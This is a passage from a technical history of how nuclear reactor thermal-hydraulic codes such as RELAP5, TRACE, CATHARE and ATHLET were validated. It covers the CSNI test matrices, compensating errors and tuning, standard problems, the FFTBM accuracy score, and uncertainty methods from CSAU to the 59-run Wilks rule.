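- the effect of gases that do not condense, in pressurised water reactors

Several of these phenomena had long concerned engineers. The Idaho team had suspected that accumulator nitrogen expelled water from Semiscale in 1970, and the reactor at Three Mile Island had lost coolant through a stuck-open valve. Quenching of fuel rods is on the list despite the many bundle tests of the 1970s and 1980s, so the number of tests for a phenomenon is a poor measure of how well engineers understand it.

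Finding gaps in the existing tests was one of the main benefits of the work. Before the matrix, a laboratory that wanted money for a new rig could argue only from its own knowledge of the literature. Afterwards, it could use the matrix's 67 tables of test conditions to show that nobody had covered a certain range.

### The supplement for Russian-designed reactors

The matrices covered Western reactor designs. After the political changes in Eastern Europe, Western and Eastern specialists wanted to know how well Western codes could calculate accidents in the VVER, the Soviet-designed pressurised water reactor. A German research ministry initiative led to a first supplement in 1995. The CSNI then formed a support group of experts from OECD countries, Eastern Europe, Russia and Ukraine, chaired by Klaus Liesch of GRS, the German reactor safety organisation. The group met five times between 1995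 and 1998, including three times in Moscow, and published its matrix in June 2001.

Both main VVER types, the VVER-440 and the larger VVER-1000, have horizontal steam generators. In the VVER-440, the top of the steam generator tubes is only about 4 metres above the core, compared with about 10 in a Western plant. By the formula for natural circulation, the flow varies with the cube root of this height, so reducing it from 10 metres to 4 lowers the flow by about a quarter if power and resistance stay the same. The VVER-440 also has loop seals in its hot legs. Water in these dips can stop steam from reaching the steam generators, and so may prevent reflux condensation, which Western plants can rely on when the circuit is half empty.

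The group considered the phenomena in the earlier matrices generally relevant to VVERs also, and concentrated on what was different. It therefore advised code teams to use the new matrix together with the two older ones. The new matrix describes ten facilities, six of them Russian and others in Finland and Hungary. The group judged them using a qualification table with five headings: facility quality, test scaling, boundary conditions, data quality and challenge to the codes. The table put into a fixed form much of what the 1994 report had recorded as notes.

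Researchers had run only one large-break test in an integral facility representing a VVER, the Russian facility SB, so the group had to take its description of the accident from the matrix for Western reactors. Validating a whole-circuit calculation of a large break in a VVER therefore depended mainly on the argument that the two kinds of reactor behave alike. The supplement leaves out shutdown accidents and accident management, which the group hoped to add later.

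*Validation Studies of Thermal-hydraulic Code for Safety Analysis of Nuclear Power Plants*, a Finnish thesis, used phenomena from the CSNI matrices to check the French system code CATHARE for VVERs. It concluded that the code was usable, but that some areas lacked experiments and needed reassessment when more data became available. Most were phenomena in the horizontal steam generators, such as condensation and the separation of steam and water inside their tubes.

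### How code teams used the matrices

Aksan reports that the developers of RELAP5, TRAC, TRACE, CATHARE and the German code ATHLET relied heavily on the CSNI matrices when they drew up their own. Each team added tests for its own needs. The ATHLET team added tests of the German emergency cooling system, which injects water into both the hot and cold legs, and the RELAP5 and TRACE teams added tests for newer American reactor designs.

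*ATHLET 3.5 Validation* (Hollands, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) divides its general matrices into eleven cross-reference tables. Eight match the classes of the 1996 integral matrix, and the other three match the large breaks, small breaks and transients of the VVER supplement. The manual then gives the integral and separate-effects tests for ATHLET itself.

For the newest version, the team presents calculations for twelve facilities and compares them with the measurements and the previous version's results. The calculations cover SB-CL-18 in LSTF, LP-LB-1 in LOFT, a test in the Russian ISB-WWER rig, and reflood tests from FEBA, FLECHT and PERICLES, among others. For many of the other tests, the manual refers to earlier calculations from more than fifty years of work on ATHLET and its predecessors. Those results support the new version only where later code changes have not affected them.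 The repeated tests are meant to catch such effects, but twelve facilities are a small sample of the matrices. A similar difficulty had undermined the task group's assumption in 1984, when it relied on comparisons that developers had already made.

Hollands and colleagues claim validation for light-water reactors, including VVERs, and their spent fuel pools, and for most accidents in pool-type research reactors. They make no claim for reactors cooled by anything other than water. A matrix lets a team set such limits by pointing to the rows it has covered.

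The Canadian nuclear industry adopted the CSNI method for its CANDU reactors, but it could not simply carry over the CSNI tests because these reactors use heavy water and hold their fuel in hundreds of horizontal pressure tubes. The Canadians divided validation into a general part and a part specific to each code. Several codes can share the general part, which has one table linking accidents to physical phenomena and another linking phenomena to data sets. The industry aimed to complete its programme by late 2000 or early 2001.

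Krištof describes a draft International Atomic Energy Agency matrix of only twelve training exercises. Trainees start with simple problems, such as steam condensing in a pressuriser, go on to separate-effects tests and LOFT L2-5, and end with a large break at the Zion plant and a tube rupture at Mihama in Japan. The small number of tests is not a drawback because the matrix is meant to train users.

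The CSNI also extended the approach beyond the reactor circuit, publishing a matrix for damaged cores (Trambauer, 2000, *In-Vessel Core Degradation Code Validation Matrix*) and, in May 2014, one for containment buildings (Nuclear Energy Agency, *Phenomena-based validation matrix for ex-vessel (containment) models and codes (Containment-CVM)*). Specialists later merged the phenomena from the CSNI reports with others for containments and advanced reactors into a list of 113, which they linked to 47 accident scenarios in twelve types of water-cooled reactor.

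TIETHYS, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's web tool for thermal-hydraulic experiments, still builds on the original work. The agency lists the tool's main references as the separate-effects matrix, the 1996 integral matrix, the VVER supplement and the 2016 report on scaling.

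## From the 1980s: compensating errors and tuning to integral data

The CSNI matrices listed the experiments that a code team should calculate. Good agreement between a code and one of these experiments can still be misleading if it results from compensating errors. The risk is greatest in integral tests, where dozens of formulas contribute to a single pressure curve or cladding temperature.

### Two errors in a small rig

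An invented example shows how this happens. A plant gives off 35 megawatts of decay heat during a small break, and a full-height rig repeats the accident at 1/2,070 of the volume and power. This is the scale of PMK-2, a Hungarian model of the VVER-440 that appears in a study published by the NRC. The rig's heaters supply 17 kilowatts. The heat left to boil away the water in the core is

B = P + M − L − S

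where P is the decay heat, M the heat that the steel walls give to the water as the pressure falls, L the loss through the insulation to the room, and S the heat that the steam generators remove.

The code has two faults. Its formula for condensation in the steam generator tubes removes 20 per cent too much heat, and its user has entered only a third of the real heat loss. As percentages of the decay heat, the terms are:

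| | Rig, real | Rig, calculated | Plant, real | Plant, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay heat, P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Heat from the steel, M | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss to the room, L | 18 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Steam generators, S | 60 | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Left to boil water, B | 42 | 42 | 44.6 | 32.9 |

In the rig the match is perfect. But a full-height rig with 1/2,070 of the cross-section has about 45 times as much wall per litre of water as the plant. If every square metre loses the same heat, a loss of 18 per cent in the rig becomes 0.4 per cent in the plant. The error in it shrinks to almost nothing and no longer hides the error in the steam generators, which is the same at any size. (The plant's thicker steel holds more heat per square metre, so the example lets M fall only to 5.)

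At 70 bar, the real plant boils away 10.4 kilograms of water per second, but the code calculates 7.7. If 30 tonnes of water stand above the top of the core, the fuel starts to uncover after 48 minutes, while the code predicts 65. In the rig, overstating the heat from the steel by 12 units would have hidden the same fault.

Correcting one error also makes the result look worse. If an engineer measures the rig's heat loss and enters the right value, the calculated boiling drops from 42 units to 30. The engineer is then tempted to restore the old figure. A separate-effects test on steam generator tubes would have shown the 20 per cent error directly.

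### Cases from reviews of the codes

The LOFT analysts had encountered the problem with RELAP4. They adjusted the code's break flow to match test L2-2 while its critical heat flux formula still contained a second error.

A clearer pair of errors came up during the peer review of TRACE, which Bajorek, Bernard and colleagues describe as a merger of the NRC's four main system codes, including RELAP5 and two versions of TRAC. The NRC hired four outside experts, who each spent about 200 hours on the manuals and did not have to run the code. They presented their findings to a panel of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which by then advised the NRC. ACRS's *Meeting of the Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2008) records the hearing.

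One of the four was Dominique Bestion, who had worked on the closure relations of CATHARE. He had analysed a test in which about 80 per cent of the condensation occurred near where cold emergency water entered the pipe, because the jet stirred the water there. TRACE had no model for this. Another speaker recalled that manufacturers often biased their models towards too little condensation at the jet, because the realistic amount made the calculation unstable. In the calculation, more of the steam then condensed in the layered flow further along the pipe, so the total could be right even though both parts were wrong. In a plant with a longer or shorter pipe beyond the injection point, only the second error would change.

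Bestion also criticised his own formula for the friction between steam and water in the core, which TRACE used. It worked well for boiling water reactors but gave too much friction in pressurised water reactors. Friction slows the steam, so more of it stays in the water and the mixture level rises. If steam fills 40 per cent of the mixture, 2.1 metres of water produces a mixture 3.5 metres high. At 45 per cent, the mixture is 3.8 metres high, enough to cover a core 3.66 metres tall. A code with this error could calculate nearly 20 centimetres too little water in the core and still get the right mixture level. Bestion objected to the formula because its error made small breaks seem less severe.

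Such corrections can be large. ACRS's *Issues Associated With Industry-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes* (2001), a letter to the NRC's chairman, cites an experiment on a boiling core in which the analysts matched the swelling only after changing the friction by a factor of five. The change had a much smaller effect on the peak cladding temperature, but it could have been decisive in predicting whether the water covered the core. An error that matters little in one accident may therefore matter in another.

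NRC's *RELAP5 and TRACE Constitutive Relations Comparison* finds that the two codes use very different closure relations, and that separate-effects data cover only a small fraction of the conditions in which the codes apply these relations. Yet RELAP5, TRACE and the Finnish code APROS all reproduced the main processes in the PMK-2 study, which simulated a 7.4 per cent cold-leg break. Codes with different closure relations can therefore match the same test, so their agreement does not show which relations are right.

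Two codes are sometimes both reported to agree with a test even though each was compared with different data. Prošek and Končar (2021), in *TRACE simulation of Semiscale S-NC-2 and S-NC-3 tests*, noticed that the RELAP5 and TRACE manuals give different amounts of water in the circuit for S-NC-2, a natural-circulation test. The flow in such tests depends strongly on how much water is left, so a shift in that amount can turn a good result into a bad one.

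### Different users, different answers

In 1981 Fabic and Andersen reported many cases where experienced users ran the same code on the same problem and got quite different results. They blamed the long lists of options in the older codes and the lack of guidance on choosing among them. TRAC-P1A, an early version of TRAC, offered only a small fraction of those options, but its assessment showed that the problem remained. Twenty years later the ACRS still found codes that let the user pick a friction formula without clear advice on which to use.

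A dispute recalled at the 2008 hearing concerned the effect of a single code option. The NRC had used TRACE to check a manufacturer's calculation for a plant that the panel's members thought was Susquehanna, a boiling water reactor, and the two peak cladding temperatures differed by about 400 °F (220 °C). The explanation offered was that the TRACE calculation left out heat radiated from the hottest rods. When the manufacturer suppressed radiation in its own code, its result also shifted by about 400 °F. An NRC developer replied that TRACE could calculate radiation but the user had not turned it on. Bestion doubted that radiation could account for more than about 100 °C, though his experience was mainly with pressurised water reactors. One member also remembered that the manufacturer had used the pessimistic Appendix K method and the NRC an only partly pessimistic one, which would make the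 results harder to compare.

Graham Wallis, by then a consultant to the committee, identified another problem. Experimenters may not have subtracted radiation when they derived a heat transfer coefficient from hot rods. If so, a code that adds radiation separately counts it twice, and a user who switches off the code's radiation model gets a better match with that experiment for the wrong reason.

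The nodalisation acts as another hidden setting. A code treats the contents of each cell as perfectly mixed, so a sharp boundary between two kinds of water blurs as it moves from cell to cell. Engineers call this numerical diffusion. For a simple scheme with short time steps, its strength is about

D = ½ u Δz

where u is the speed of the water and Δz the length of a cell. After a time t, the boundary has spread over a distance of about √(2Dt). With water moving at one metre per second and cells one metre long, a boundary spreads over about 4.5 metres in 20 seconds. With cells of 25 centimetres it spreads over 2.2 metres. Two users who calculate a slug of boron-free water on its way to the core would therefore disagree about how abruptly it arrives, although they use the same code and the same formulas.

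For an NRC report on the Russian integral facility PSB-VVER, engineers built three TRACE models that differ mainly in their components and cells. Comparing such models shows how much the results depend on the user's choices. Having three models also gives an analyst three chances to match the data, and only the plant calculation would show whether the best one matched by luck.

### The International Standard Problems

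Blind calculations make tuning impossible, at least for the first attempt. In about 1976 the NRC's licensing staff began setting Standard Problems to study the industry's codes, and the CSNI soon started an international series. The laboratory running the experiment gives participants a description of the rig, the starting conditions and the operators' actions. Each group submits a calculation, which the organisers compare with the measurements. Participants in a blind problem get the measurements only after submitting, whereas those in an open problem already have them. Because many groups use the same few codes, the comparison also shows the differences between users.

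ISP-26, based on the 5 per cent break test SB-CL-18 in LSTF, was an open problem, meaning that participants could see the measured results before calculating the test. Having the results helps with diagnosis. For example, the Korean engineers who calculated this test could trace their late loop-seal clearing to too much water in the steam generator tubes. But an open problem is poor evidence of predictive power, because a group can keep refining its mesh until the seal clears at the right time.

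ISP-27 was a blind exercise based on BETHSY test 9.1b, which simulated a two-inch (5-centimetre) cold-leg break without high-pressure injection. The operators opened the steam generators' relief valves only after the rods had begun to overheat. Errors are hard to hide in such a sequence, because if a code overpredicts the rate of water loss, the calculated rods overheat too early and the simulated operators open the valves too early, which changes the rest of the calculation. Prošek and Končar recalculated the test with TRACE and RELAP5 in a 2022 report published by the NRC, when the test results were already available.

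For ISP-50, the CSNI used a test on the Korean rig ATLAS, which has two hot legs and four cold legs, like the Korean APR1400 reactor it represents. The break was in a line that injects emergency water directly into the vessel, and at plant scale it was a six-inch (15-centimetre) hole with half the area of the pipe. Veronese, in *TRACE Code Validation for DVI Line Break LOCA in the ATLAS Facility*, used this test to look for the limits of TRACE. The CSNI ran a blind phase followed by an open one, which let the organisers see how much each group's result improved once the group had seen the measurements. Some of that improvement comes from correcting mistakes in the input and some from adjustment, and the comparison alone does not separate them.

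Because a test can be blind only once, Fabic and Andersen gave special weight to what they called "virgin" tests, in new facilities or of a new kind. They considered it impractical to withhold the data that important facilities produced, and thought that one or two Standard Problems a year were far too few to establish a code's accuracy. By 2008 the TRACE team had included both SB-CL-18 and BETHSY 9.1b in its assessment, but the results of those tests had been public for years.

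### Rules against tuning

Fabic and Andersen defined tuning as recalculating a test with known results, while changing inputs, options, cells or even formulas, until the agreement is as good as possible. They noticed that analysts often chose new "optimum" values for the next experiment, even in the same rig, without a technical reason. A code tuned this way through a series of increasingly complex tests may match many of them and still be unable to predict the next.

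Their remedy was to freeze each released version of the code and have people who had not worked on it assess it. Each contractor had to make its own best guess at the cells and options and submit the result, however poor. Only then could it try other inputs to find the cause of any errors, and it reported its findings to the developers. The NRC split series of related tests among several contractors so that nobody could carry an adjustment from one test to the next. It also gave at least one important test to more than one contractor, to measure how much the results depended on the user. Under this programme the NRC paid Sandia National Laboratories to check RELAP5/MOD1, a code written in Idaho, against both integral and separate-effects tests.

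Developers should adjust a closure relation only to separate-effects data, where few other errors can interfere, and use integral tests to check the result. Fabic and Andersen planned 282 cases over four to five years: 124 integral tests, 95 separate-effects tests and 63 basic experiments on simple flows. They removed experiments from the basic group that developers had already used to fit the code's formulas. Without the separate-effects tests and basic experiments, they argued, nobody could be sure that the code was more than a "black box" tuned to particular data.

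The same reasoning applies to cell size. If an analyst matches rig data using fine cells and then models the plant with coarse ones, numerical diffusion changes and the validation no longer applies. The analyst should divide the rig and the plant in the same way. This is easiest for full-height rigs, where a cell in the core or a steam generator tube can have the same length in both. It is harder in a downcomer, where a single cell around a narrow rig would span several metres of the plant vessel's circumference.

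Any change to the code can stop errors elsewhere from cancelling out, so in principle the team should repeat every test in its matrix. Fabic and Andersen judged this infeasible. They proposed repeating one test from each important integral facility, along with the cases that the previous version had calculated badly. This selection covers known weaknesses but is less likely to include a test that the old version matched by luck, because the good result gives nobody a reason to choose it.

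Practice often fell short of these rules. In 2001 the ACRS called assessment one of the weakest links in the NRC's review. Some manufacturers had submitted codes with few comparisons or none. Others showed selected results from one LOFT test without explaining the choice. Until about 1999 the NRC staff had mostly seen the calculations that manufacturers selected. They had since begun to obtain working copies of the codes and run them, which also let them check that a program did what its manual described.

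In *Review of TRACE V5.0*, Bestion found most of the code's closure relations adequate and noted that the developers had added "some tuning on experimental data" where they thought it necessary. He complained that they had not analysed some of the validation calculations enough, and suggested at the hearing that they had lacked the time. He asked for a table matching every closure relation to the separate-effects tests that support it, with the range of conditions covered. One of the code's criteria for when steam and water separate into layers in a pipe came from the Mannheim hot-leg tests. The hot legs there contained a device for steering emergency water into the vessel, which affects the flooding limit, so Bestion wanted the criterion to be a user option instead of the default.

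Compensating errors and tuning are hard to check for when analysts don't document their choices. In a University of Pisa thesis, Kovtonyuk proposed a set of standard documents for each facility, including the reference data, a report on the quality of the calculation and a handbook explaining the input model. With these, a second analyst could trace an adjusted coefficient to its origin.

### Zuber, Wulff and the equations of the codes

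Some critics thought there was a more basic problem in the conservation equations, which the closure relations are meant to complete. Novak Zuber, then on the AEC staff, reviewed RELAP4 in 1974 and concluded that its momentum equation was wrong. According to the ACRS, nobody corrected the error at the time because its effect on peak cladding temperature in a large break seemed small.

The difficulty arises because momentum has a direction. When water turns a corner at a pipe junction, the wall exerts a force on it, and an equation for flow along a straight pipe omits this force. The code can then calculate a pressure rise that has no physical cause. At the 2008 hearing, Wallis mentioned a junction in TRACE that behaved like a pump.

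Such a fault can stay hidden for years. Analysts commonly adjust the friction losses in a plant model until it reproduces the known pressures at full power, and the adjusted losses compensate for the error at the junction. The adjustment works only while the flow pattern stays the same, so it no longer fits when a large break reverses the flow in one loop. Wallis asked the NRC staff whether it mattered if a coefficient called friction was really compensating for something else, so long as the code worked. He then asked whether a neural network fitted to all the assessment data would be any different.

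In 2001 the ACRS accepted that the codes had satisfied the regulations when analysts combined them with pessimistic assumptions and careful review. It was concerned that companies wanted to remove some of the pessimism, for example to run plants at 20 per cent higher power. It also noted that several codes descended from the early RELAP programs, so a manufacturer's code and the NRC's own could contain the same mistake. It asked for a study of when and why the codes give reasonable results, and suggested running them with alternative momentum equations and with the approximate terms doubled or halved.

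Wolfgang Wulff, who like Zuber had been a consultant at the committee's 1995 meeting on thermal hydraulics (ACRS's *Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (1995)), went further. In *Critical review of conservation equations for two-phase flow* (2011), he accepted that the general two-fluid equations were sound but argued that TRACE applied them incorrectly. He held that its local mass balances conflicted with conservation of mass in the whole reactor, that its equation for heat transfer from the fuel was wrong, and that it did not balance momentum properly where pipes branch.

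On tuning, Wulff argued that TRACE relies on numerical diffusion far stronger than real turbulence, that this diffusion depends on scale, and that the developers had tuned the code to small experiments. He argued that adjustable coefficients, some also dependent on scale, could then make the code agree with small integral rigs and isolated full-size components. He concluded that the code was not reliable for a full-size plant, where the components interact.

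Hoxie, Mahaffy and colleagues (2011) replied in the same issue with *Letter to the Editor on the paper by W. Wulff*. Other specialists also sent letters, and Wulff (2012) answered in *Author's response to Letters to the Editor*. Chris Hoxie, who headed the NRC's code development branch, had already defended TRACE at the ACRS hearing, calling TRACE 5.0 one of the most heavily assessed codes the agency had ever sponsored. His colleague William Krotiuk stressed that its results held within the range of that assessment. Bestion had found no "big flaw" likely to lead to a wrong conclusion about safety, but said more checks were needed to show that none existed. He agreed that an effect of about 100 degrees on an accident would count as big. He was satisfied with the momentum equation because TRACE calculated the swinging of water in a U-shaped tube almost perfectly. Sanjoy Banerjee, who chaired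 the hearing, remarked that such a tube probably has no junction, and the critics saw the problem at junctions.

Bestion and colleagues later reported that the accuracy of system codes may not depend on the size of the experiment. That is evidence against Wulff, but the largest integral rigs available to them had 1/48 of a plant's volume, and adjusting the code to rigs across that range would also be expected to produce uniform agreement. The full-size tests at Mannheim and Marviken are stronger evidence against him, although each covers one part of the circuit. Wulff called the calculated velocities and fuel temperatures questionable because nobody had quantified how the flawed equations affect them. Errors in an equation do not by themselves show that the plant result is wrong by an amount that matters, and the experiment the ACRS had proposed in 2001 was designed to find out whether it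 is.

At the 2008 hearing, committee member Said Abdel-Khalik asked whether "no big flaw" also held for new reactors with passive cooling, in which very small pressure differences drive the flow. Bestion answered that he had considered only the existing generation of reactors, and agreed to limit the claim to them.

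## From 1989: measuring agreement and carrying uncertainty to the plant

For a long time engineers judged a calculation by plotting it over the measurement and grading the agreement as excellent, reasonable, minimal or unqualified. Roughly, an excellent calculation stayed within the measurement error, and a reasonable one had the right shape but the wrong values. A calculation was minimal if it was wrong but the analyst understood why, and unqualified if nobody could explain the error.

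Grading of this kind catches gross failures, such as a code that never predicts that the fuel dries out. But the grade depends on the judgment of the person who gives it, and a confident analyst can raise a result from unqualified to minimal by offering an explanation. Grades also make it hard to tell whether a new version of a code is better than the last. A regulator cannot work out from a grade of "reasonable" how many degrees off a plant calculation might be.

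### A score for each calculation

In the 1990s engineers at the University of Pisa introduced a numerical measure, the Fast Fourier Transform Based Method. A Fourier transform splits a curve that varies with time into waves of different frequencies and gives the size, or amplitude, of each. Prošek and Mavko (2009), in *Quantitative Code Assessment with Fast Fourier Transform Based Method*, describe the steps. The analyst subtracts the measured curve from the calculated one, transforms both the difference and the measured curve, adds up the amplitudes of each, and divides:

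AA = Σ |ΔF̃(fₙ)| / Σ |F̃_exp(fₙ)|

Here F_exp is the measured curve, ΔF is the calculated curve minus the measured one, the tilde marks a transform, and fₙ are the frequencies. The average amplitude, AA, is 0 for a perfect calculation and 1 when the error is as large as the signal.

For example, suppose the pressure at four equally spaced moments is 150, 90, 70 and 50 bar, and the code calculates 150, 80, 60 and 50. The difference is 0, −10, −10 and 0. Four points a, b, c and d have only three amplitudes, apart from a constant factor that cancels:

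a + b + c + d,  √[(a − c)² + (b − d)²],  |a − b + c − d|

The amplitudes for the measured curve are 360, 89 and 80, which sum to 529. Those for the difference are 20, 14 and 0, which sum to 34. The average amplitude is 34/529 = 0.064. A real analysis uses at least 512 points per curve.

The analyst repeats this for 20 to 25 quantities and combines the results into a weighted average. Each weight is the product of three factors, which reflect measurement accuracy, the quantity's importance for safety, and its typical error relative to that of the primary pressure (the pressure in the reactor circuit).

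| Quantity | Measurement | Safety | Normalisation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary pressure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Cladding temperatures | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Fluid temperatures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Mass of water | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Flow rates | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

If a calculation scores 0.08 on primary pressure, 0.35 on a cladding temperature and 0.90 on the break flow, the total is (1.00 × 0.08 + 1.08 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.90)/2.28 = 0.28.

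The Pisa engineers rated a total of up to 0.3 very good, up to 0.5 good, up to 0.7 poor, and anything higher very poor. They accepted a calculation if its total was below 0.4 and its primary pressure scored below 0.1. Cai, D'Auria and Shan's *Review of Application of FFTBM Method for Code Accuracy Quantification* (2022) says they did not choose 0.3 because few analysts could reach it without a very detailed nodalisation and very good knowledge of the test conditions. According to *Accuracy Assessments with Fast Fourier Transform Based Method (FFTBM)*, the 0.4 limit is based on several hundred calculations. A limit chosen this way separates typical calculations from unusually bad ones, but it is not directly tied to how accurate a calculation has to be for a plant to be safe.

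The example above also shows how an average can hide a fault, since the total was "very good" despite a 90 per cent error in the break flow. Similarly, 14 calculations of the LOFT test L2-5 all scored below 0.4, although reviewers had graded one curve as unqualified in each of two calculations. In one, the steam generator pressure oscillated for no physical reason. In the other, the water entering the core dropped to about 47 °C, as cold as the emergency water. Strictly, an analyst who finds an unqualified curve should not compute a score, so the method still needs the older grading as a first step.

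The score is more useful for comparing different analysts' calculations of the same test. In a Korean exercise on the ATLAS rig, seven calculations with one code, MARS-KS, scored from 0.204 (very good) to 0.777 (very poor). For a large break in the Canadian rig RD-14M, Cai and colleagues list six pairs of blind and open scores. In five pairs, the score improved by 0.03 to 0.07 once the analysts had seen the data. These comparisons work only if every calculation is scored on the same quantities. A calculation of a LOFT test without feedwater scored 0.027, but on just two quantities.

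### The false edge

Andrej Prošek and his colleagues at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana found a flaw in the method's mathematics. When they applied the method to a severe-accident test, the score got worse as the cladding heated up and then improved as it cooled, although the calculation was still wrong.

This happens because the transform treats a record as one period of a repeating pattern. After a LOCA the pressure record ends near zero, and in the repetition it jumps back to 150 bar. A sudden jump contains many high frequencies, so it adds to the sum of amplitudes even though no such jump occurred in the experiment. Prošek and Leskovar, in *Use of Fast Fourier Transform for Sensitivity Analysis*, suspect that the method's developers were not sufficiently aware of this.

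Their remedy is to play the record forwards and then backwards. The measured pressures in the example become 150, 90, 70, 50, 50, 70, 90 and 150, which can repeat without a jump. With so few points the result rises only from 0.064 to 0.067. But for the real pressure record of L2-5 the sum of amplitudes drops from 25.9 to 16.3. This sum is the denominator, so the same error gives a score 59 per cent higher, and a pressure curve that had passed with 0.07 would fail with 0.11. An edge in the difference curve raises the numerator, so mirroring can also lower a score.

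For the 14 calculations of L2-5, the average total rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Prošek and Mavko kept the limit at 0.4 for the time being, so the same calculations came much closer to failing. They suspected that the normalisation factors, which the Pisa engineers had set using uncorrected scores, partly compensated for the edge, but they had not tested this.

They also found an error caused by how the results were submitted. The hot-leg pressure in L2-5 dropped within a tenth of a second, but eight groups had submitted only one value every half second. For most of these groups, the resulting mismatch at the start reduced accuracy more than anything that followed.

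### The best-estimate rule and the CSAU method

A score describes one calculation of one experiment. To license a plant, a regulator needs to know how wrong a calculation may be where there is no measurement to compare it with. Under Appendix K nobody had to estimate this error, because the pessimistic assumptions were supposed to cover it.

In 1988 the NRC amended section 50.46 to allow a second option. An applicant could use a realistic code, but had to identify its uncertainties, estimate their effect, and show with high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011), the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.157 set this probability at 95 per cent or more. The licensing argument became

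Probability (actual peak temperature ≤ 1,204 °C) ≥ 0.95

An applicant no longer has to rely on each pessimistic assumption actually making the accident worse, but now has to know how large the code's errors are.

The NRC's method for estimating the uncertainty of a plant calculation was Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), which its developers demonstrated in 1989 on a large break with the code TRAC-PF1. Experts first listed the phenomena in the accident and ranked them by importance, which left fewer than ten uncertain inputs, such as a multiplier on a heat transfer formula. They used experiments to assign each input a range, then ran the code about 100 times, changing the inputs one at a time, two at a time, and so on.

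A hundred runs are too few to show how often rare combinations occur, and in 1989 each run was expensive. The analysts therefore fitted a polynomial, called a response surface, to the results, which let them approximate the peak temperature for any set of inputs. They put about 50,000 random sets of inputs into the polynomial and found the temperature that 95 per cent of the results stayed below.

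The polynomial limits the number of inputs. A quadratic in n inputs has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, and each needs at least one run, so seven inputs require at least 36 runs and forty require at least 861. The experts therefore have to discard most uncertainties before anyone has calculated their effect. A smooth polynomial is also a poor match for a process that switches on at a threshold, such as the early rewet in LOFT.

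The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2005) extended the approach from LOCAs to accident and transient analysis in general. The developer first defines what the calculation has to show and which phenomena matter, then assembles the experiments, builds the model, and judges whether it is adequate, both formula by formula and as a whole. The guide does not require a full uncertainty analysis for events other than LOCAs, and "suitably conservative" inputs are enough for most of them. A 2009 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency also recognises an intermediate option, in which the analyst runs a realistic code with pessimistic starting conditions.

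### Why 59 runs

In 1994 GRS proposed a method in which the analyst gives every uncertain input a range and a probability distribution, draws random values for all of them at once, and runs the code. The analyst then repeats the draw and the run. The method requires no polynomial and no short list of inputs. A formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs needed.

Let T₉₅ be the peak temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T₉₅, but a single random run has a probability of 0.95 of falling below it. The probability that n independent runs all fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. For 58 runs this is 0.051, and for 59 runs

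0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

With 59 runs, the probability that at least one result lies above T₉₅ is 1 − 0.0485, or just over 95 per cent. The highest of the 59 results is therefore an upper bound on T₉₅ with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation uses only the results, so the number of runs is the same for five uncertain inputs as for a hundred.

However, the bound depends on chance. The probability that the hottest of 59 runs exceeds the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or 45 per cent, so two analysts with identical models can report quite different bounds. With 93 runs, the second-hottest result satisfies the same 95 per cent conditions, and the probability that it exceeds the 99th percentile falls to 24 per cent. For this reason, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends considering more runs.

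The rule also requires every run to finish, because a run that crashes may have been the hottest, and leaving it out biases the result. A cautious analyst who has run 93 cases can count one crashed run as the hottest and use the highest temperature from the rest.

Both 95 per cent figures refer to the results that this code would produce with these input ranges, not directly to the plant. If the ranges are too narrow, or the code leaves out a process, 59 runs give a bound on the wrong distribution, and more runs would not correct this.

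Researchers also disagree over whether probabilities suit this kind of uncertainty at all. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, separate real randomness from lack of knowledge. They argue that lack of knowledge often justifies no more than an interval, although nuclear analysts commonly use probability distributions for both. For example, a friction coefficient in a code has one best value for a given flow. The analyst does not know that value, but it does not vary randomly from one accident to the next.

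If ten inputs are uncertain and independent, the probability that a random sample puts all ten in their worst tenth is one in ten billion. But if developers derived several of the formulas from the same experiments, one bad measurement could make all of those formulas wrong in the same direction. The GRS method lets analysts specify such links if they know about them.

### The Uncertainty Methods Study

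In 1996 the CSNI began a comparison to test the methods themselves. It chose the small-break test SB-CL-18 in LSTF, and five teams each applied their own method to it, running their codes about 340 times in total.

Three of the teams, from GRS, the Spanish fuel company ENUSA and the French institute IRSN, used random sampling. A British team from AEA Technology also varied the inputs, but without statistics. It set a range for each input and left the analyst to combine values within the ranges. This avoids the dispute about probability but makes the result depend on which combinations the analyst tries.

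Engineers at the University of Pisa collected calculations of similar experiments, measured how far each result was from the data, and applied the same errors to the new calculation, instead of estimating uncertainties in the inputs. They used ten experiments for the RELAP5 code and five for CATHARE.

The calculated ranges enclosed the measurements. The methods gave similar ranges for the pressure and the mass of water in the circuit, but significantly different ranges for the peak cladding temperature of the hottest rod. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the differences to the accuracy of each team's basic calculation, the way each team modelled the rig, and the input ranges. Pisa's two results also differed, perhaps partly because of the unequal number of experiments.

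Enclosing the data is a lenient test, because a range can pass just by being wide. A range from 300 to 1,200 °C would have contained the measured peak but been useless to a regulator. The measurements had also been available since an earlier Standard Problem. The study is better evidence that analysts' choices affect the results than that the methods work.

### BEMUSE, from LOFT to Zion

The CSNI's next programme, BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation), started in January 2004 and concerned large breaks. In the first five phases, participants described their methods, calculated LOFT L2-5, estimated the uncertainty of that calculation, and then repeated both steps for a full-size plant. The sixth phase was a summary.

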